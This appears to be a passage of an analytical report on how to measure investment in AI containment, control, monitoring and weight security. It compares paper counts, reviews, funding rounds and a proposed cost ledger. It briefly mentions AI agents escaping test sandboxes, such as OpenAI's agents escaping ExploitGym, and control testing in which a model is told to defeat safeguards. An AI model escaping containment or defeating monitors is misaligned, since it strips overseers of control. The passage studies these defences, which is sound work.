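A classification published in 2026 shows the effect of these choices. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as AI safety and put each of those into one of 17 classes. The largest class was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers. Safeguards had 199, monitoring 53 and control 9, and there was no class for containment.

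Anyone who wants a figure for containment from these data has to use other classes. The share of those classes is the number of papers in them divided by 2,328.

| Classes counted as containment | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Control and monitoring | 62 | 2.7% |
| Control, monitoring and safeguards | 261 | 11.2% |
| The same three plus alignment training, which Mitchell would include | 718 | 30.8% |

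For the same papers, the largest figure is about 80 times the smallest. Someone could quote 0.4% to show neglect or 11.2% to show a respectable effort, or nearly a third with Mitchell's categories.

None of the rows measures containment. A paper on egress controls for agents would have fallen into one of the 17 classes, or outside safety as work on general capabilities. The true share could be below 0.4%, because a paper on control doesn't have to involve a boundary. It could also be several per cent, if many of the 199 papers on safeguards are about sandboxes. The compilers have published their data and the instructions they gave the model, so someone could sort the 2,328 papers again with an eighteenth class for containment. That would take little work and give a better figure than any in the table, though it would still miss papers that the first sort had placed outside safety.

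Machine-learning conferences are also a poor place to look. Nine control papers in eight years is strikingly few, given the size of control's own conference, and the compilers warn that much safety research appears only in preprints, workshops, reports and blog posts. Containment is probably undercounted more than other subjects, because Guillotine and Airlock are designs for processors, hypervisors and operating systems, and researchers in those fields have their own conferences.

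Adding preprints would fix part of this but cause a different distortion, because a count of papers gives an untested design the same weight as one that people have built, attacked and repaired. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026), for example, is about containment in both name and substance. In its design, an agent has to propose each action, and the system checks the action before and after it happens, under six constraints that work together. The paper argues for these constraints by matching kinds of attack to the constraints that should stop them. It acknowledges that somebody still needs to build prototypes and test them against adversaries.

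### A review that ranks the same work in the opposite order

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey, counts preprints and blog posts as outputs along with formal papers. Its 2025 edition has 25 entries under *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, which covers methods that work mostly without looking inside the model. Control is the largest entry, with 22 outputs. Unlearning has 18, chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble) has 17, and safeguards have 6.

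| Class | Papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Outputs in the 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | 22 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 17 (written reasoning only) |
| Safeguards | 199 | 6 |

The order is exactly reversed. The headings don't match perfectly, because the review's monitoring entry covers only one kind of monitoring. But much of the reversal probably comes from where researchers publish. Control researchers often write for forums, as the scattered papers and blog posts of the field's early years suggest, and the review collects those posts but the conferences don't. As a result, someone could cite a respectable source to show either that control is flourishing or that it hardly exists.

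The review has no entry for boxing or sandboxing. The closest match is "secure containers", part of an entry on guaranteed-safe AI that has five outputs. In a secure container, a gatekeeper program lets through only actions that it can prove safe. The review also lists some containment work under other headings. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, listed under safeguards, describes a scheme in which a separate program enforces rules on what an agent may do with data from untrusted sources. Much of that is containment by any strict definition. Another output under safeguards is a form of runtime monitoring that summarises an agent's use of a computer so that people can spot misuse.

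Part of the gap is deliberate, because the reviewers left out work close to products, along with standards, automated cybersecurity and data centres built to RAND's fourth security level. They also disclose that they spent only about two hours on each entry. These limits are sensible for a survey of research, but they make investment in both containment and weight security look smaller, because much of the work on boundaries and secure servers happens in products and data centres.

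The number of papers in an area can be a poor measure of the effort going into it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) estimates that at least 100 people work full-time on safeguards, which is more than 16 for each of the six outputs. That makes sense if most of them build and maintain filters for commercial products and seldom write papers. Safeguards is one of the smaller areas of safety research by outputs, but it may be one of the larger ones by staff.

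A taxonomy of technical AI safety from the same year, one researcher's rough attempt, sorts the work more cleanly. It has a heading for "containment & sandboxing", which it describes as limiting an agent's external access and enforcing least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Runtime monitoring, unlearning and model theft each have separate headings, but AI control has none. The heading that includes the word "control" covers systems that learn by trial and error while staying within safety constraints, so research on hostile models would be split among red-teaming, monitoring and sandboxing. The taxonomy shows that someone could separate containment from related work, but it doesn't measure how much work falls under each heading.

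### Engineering that never becomes a paper

The best evidence against the claim that containment is neglected is a May 2026 article in which Anthropic, writing about its products, called containment the area where its engineering "has devoted the most effort". If a leading AI developer puts more engineering into containment than into anything else, the claim looks mistaken.

The sentence supports only the narrower claim that containment gets more effort than supervision. Anthropic was comparing two ways to limit the damage an agent can do: supervision, through a user's approval or an automatic reviewer, and containment, which restricts what the agent can reach. The article doesn't compare containment with alignment training or interpretability, and it gives no figures for staff, hours or dollars.

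Some of the containment work would have been necessary even without any worry about AI. For claude.ai, much of it was work that any service running strangers' programs has to do, against what Anthropic calls "a more traditional threat model". An estimate of the investment could therefore exclude this work as ordinary cloud security, or include all of it because Claude writes the code inside the container. Including it fits the meaning of containment better, since a boundary limits what a system can reach whatever the reason for building it. But the total can then grow simply because Anthropic has more customers.

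A count of conference papers would include almost none of this work. Anthropic described its designs in an engineering article and released the code of the Claude Code sandbox so that others could inspect it. Both are more useful to someone building a sandbox than many conference papers.

Totals for engineering have the opposite fault, because they count every sandbox equally, even those never tested against a hostile model. In June 2026, such a total would have included the ExploitGym sandboxes, which OpenAI's agents had already escaped, and any money Anthropic had spent on isolation that was not in place.

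So the industry may be spending a great deal on sandboxes and very little on boundaries that have survived a capable model trying to get out. The complaint of neglect is much more plausible for these boundaries than for sandboxes. Neither Guillotine nor Airlock has been tested against such a model, and the architecture with six constraints has not been tested at all. Companies may have done more of this testing in private, but neither the paper counts nor Anthropic's sentence can show how much.

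### Pledges and funding rounds

Spending would be a better measure if anyone reported it by safeguard. The largest recent sum comes from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced on 18 September that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation. Together they would spend an average of at least $400 million a year. In embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They will evaluate and attack models, assess alignment, test safeguards and check whether the company keeps its commitments.

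Descriptions of the investment became broader as the news spread. Two days later, the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters story, added the two sums together but still gave the purpose as model evaluation. In October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that each company expected to invest the money in "AI safety". That article opens with models getting out of their test environments, so a reader could easily conclude that the companies had pledged $2 billion to keep models contained.

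The evaluators may well attack a sandbox when they test safeguards, but the announcement gives no breakdown of the amount, and it also describes many details of how embedded evaluation will work as unsettled. The whole amount counts as evaluation until someone publishes a breakdown.

Tom's Guide also repeats a documentary's figure that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 on AI safety. The Shallow Review had estimated at least 100 people on safeguards alone, and more than 500, "in some sense", on adjusting models' behaviour through training. These estimates must use different definitions of safety. If the definition can change the count for the whole field by a factor of three or more, a figure for one safeguard deserves even more suspicion.

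Investors' money is easier to trace because start-ups announce their funding. Four rounds from 2026 show what investors are funding. Kahn reports on the largest in *Daytona, a startup building the ‘agentic cloud,’ valued at $1 billion* (2026). The other three appear in Dina's *a16z leads a $20M seed in AI agent startup Runta* (2026), Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) and Tech.eu's *Boxd raises $2M to build cloud infrastructure for AI coding agents* (2026).

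| Company | Round | What it sells | Where the money belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | $60 million | Virtual machines that agents can start and copy very fast | Partly containment, largely ordinary computing |
| Runta | $20 million | Sandboxes and guardrails together | Containment and probably monitoring, in unknown shares |
| Capsule | $7 million | Checks on an agent's actions, with the power to block them | Runtime monitoring |
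| Boxd | $2 million | Isolated virtual machines for coding agents | Partly containment, partly ordinary computing |

The funding rounds total $89 million. The total is $82 million without Capsule, and $62 million without Capsule or Runta. None of the companies separates containment from the rest.

Daytona is the hardest to classify. A sandbox that gives an agent only the software and network access it needs is containment, and Kahn describes it as generally the safer way to run an agent. But Daytona's main selling point is speed. It can start a new sandbox in 60 milliseconds, according to its chief executive, Ivan Burazin, whereas the large cloud providers take at least 30 seconds. An agent can also copy the machine it is working on and try several approaches at once. Leading AI companies use these machines to let models practise tasks repeatedly during training. The same purchase can therefore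 limit what a current model can reach and help make the next one more capable.

Counting all spending on sandboxes as containment would greatly overstate the investment in containment. Burazin, who sells sandboxes, estimates in a rough calculation that Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September, would need $2.8 billion worth of them to serve 100 million users. If that is anywhere near right, this one product would add more to the containment total than Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend on evaluation in five years, even though nearly all of the money would pay for processors and memory that the agents need anyway. Daytona's $1 billion valuation is an even worse measure, since it reflects what investors expect the company to earn. Daytona has raised about $91 million in total.

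Isolation can be a distinct piece of work, as it is at Boxd. Like microVMs, Boxd's virtual machines leave out features such as simulated webcams, audio devices and USB ports, and the engineering hours spent removing them count as containment. Yet a co-founder says every coding agent needs a real computer "rather than a disposable sandbox", so a search of funding news for companies that call their product a sandbox could find Daytona but miss Boxd.

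Even a complete list of grants from safety funders, sorted by safeguard, would leave out the money behind most of the safety papers. The conference classification found a known safety organisation or funder behind only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that could be retrieved in full, about 16%. By its own estimate, it missed roughly a tenth of the connections. It also found Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, and no other philanthropic funder in more than 10. These acknowledgement counts don't show how much each funder gave.

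### A ledger with five lines

A company that wanted a usable figure could keep a ledger with one line for each safeguard.

| Line | What goes on it | What stays off it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Isolating the running system, egress controls, credential handling, limits on tools | The computer the agent would need anyway |
| Capability restriction | Filtering training data, unlearning, tests that an ability is gone | Training a model to refuse |
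| AI control | Attacks by a model told to defeat the safeguards, and measures added only in case it is hostile | The sandbox and monitor under attack, if the company would have them anyway |
| Runtime monitoring | Monitors, logs, people who answer alerts, systems that halt a model | Fixed rules that block an action without judging it |
| Weight security | Encryption, limits on access, checks for tampering | Protection of business records |

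Alignment training doesn't belong in any of the five spending categories, and neither does general model evaluation, unless it tests one of the five. The total for capability restriction will be understated, because a company that holds back a model loses revenue, which isn't counted as spending. Withholding Mythos Preview for months may have cost Anthropic more than any amount of data filtering would, but that loss would not appear in the total.

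A company should count each dollar once. When work serves two purposes, the company can estimate how much it would save by dropping each one, and assign that amount to that purpose. It then splits any cost that either purpose alone would require equally between the two, and reports this shared amount beside their totals.

The payroll company's cap on outgoing data, for example, restricts both the agent and a thief copying the weights. Dropping either purpose would save nothing, because the other would still require the cap, so half the cost is counted as containment and half as weight security. The equal split is arbitrary, but it keeps the total from exceeding what the company spent, and readers can apply a different split because the shared amount is visible.

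The rule also keeps the company from counting all this spending as AI control. The company would run a sandbox and a monitor even for an agent it trusted, so only the additional cost of preparing for a hostile agent counts as control, which will usually make control look cheap.

Suppose the payroll company spends $10 million in a year running its agent and keeping it safe. Here is how much of that would count as containment under the ledger and two of the definitions above. All amounts are invented and in millions of dollars.

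| Item | Cost | The ledger | Stelling and colleagues | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers the agent needs anyway | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolation, egress controls and credential handling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cap on outgoing data | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Monitors, logs and people to answer alerts | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Tests with an agent told to attack | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing the ability to write malware | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
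| Encryption of the weights and limits on access | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Alignment training | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| **Total counted as containment** | **10.0 spent** | **1.2** | **1.9** | **5.4** |

Containment accounts for 12%, 19% or 54% of the same budget, depending on how the term is defined. The company's data cap is the only item counted in both the 12% and the 19%. The rest of the 19% pays for guarding a file that the agent never touches. If the company cut its isolation budget to zero, the ledger's figure would fall to $0.2 million, but the figure under Stelling and colleagues' definition would stay at $1.9 million.

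The ledger also needs to show which sandboxes have been tested. Beside each item on the containment line, the company could note when someone last had a model try to break through it, how capable that model was, and whether it succeeded. If the payroll company had spent its $0.6 million only on attacking the monitor, the $1.2 million for containment would have no test recorded beside it. A critic would then be right that nobody had tested the company's boundary, whatever share of the budget it took.

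Even a careful spending figure can't show that containment is neglected unless we also know roughly what more money would buy. Twelve per cent may be plenty for a company with a finished, well-tested sandbox, but far too little for one about to give its agent internet access. In Anthropic's tests, the isolation was missing because of a misunderstanding with a partner. Someone could have discovered the problem at very little cost by checking whether the machines were online.
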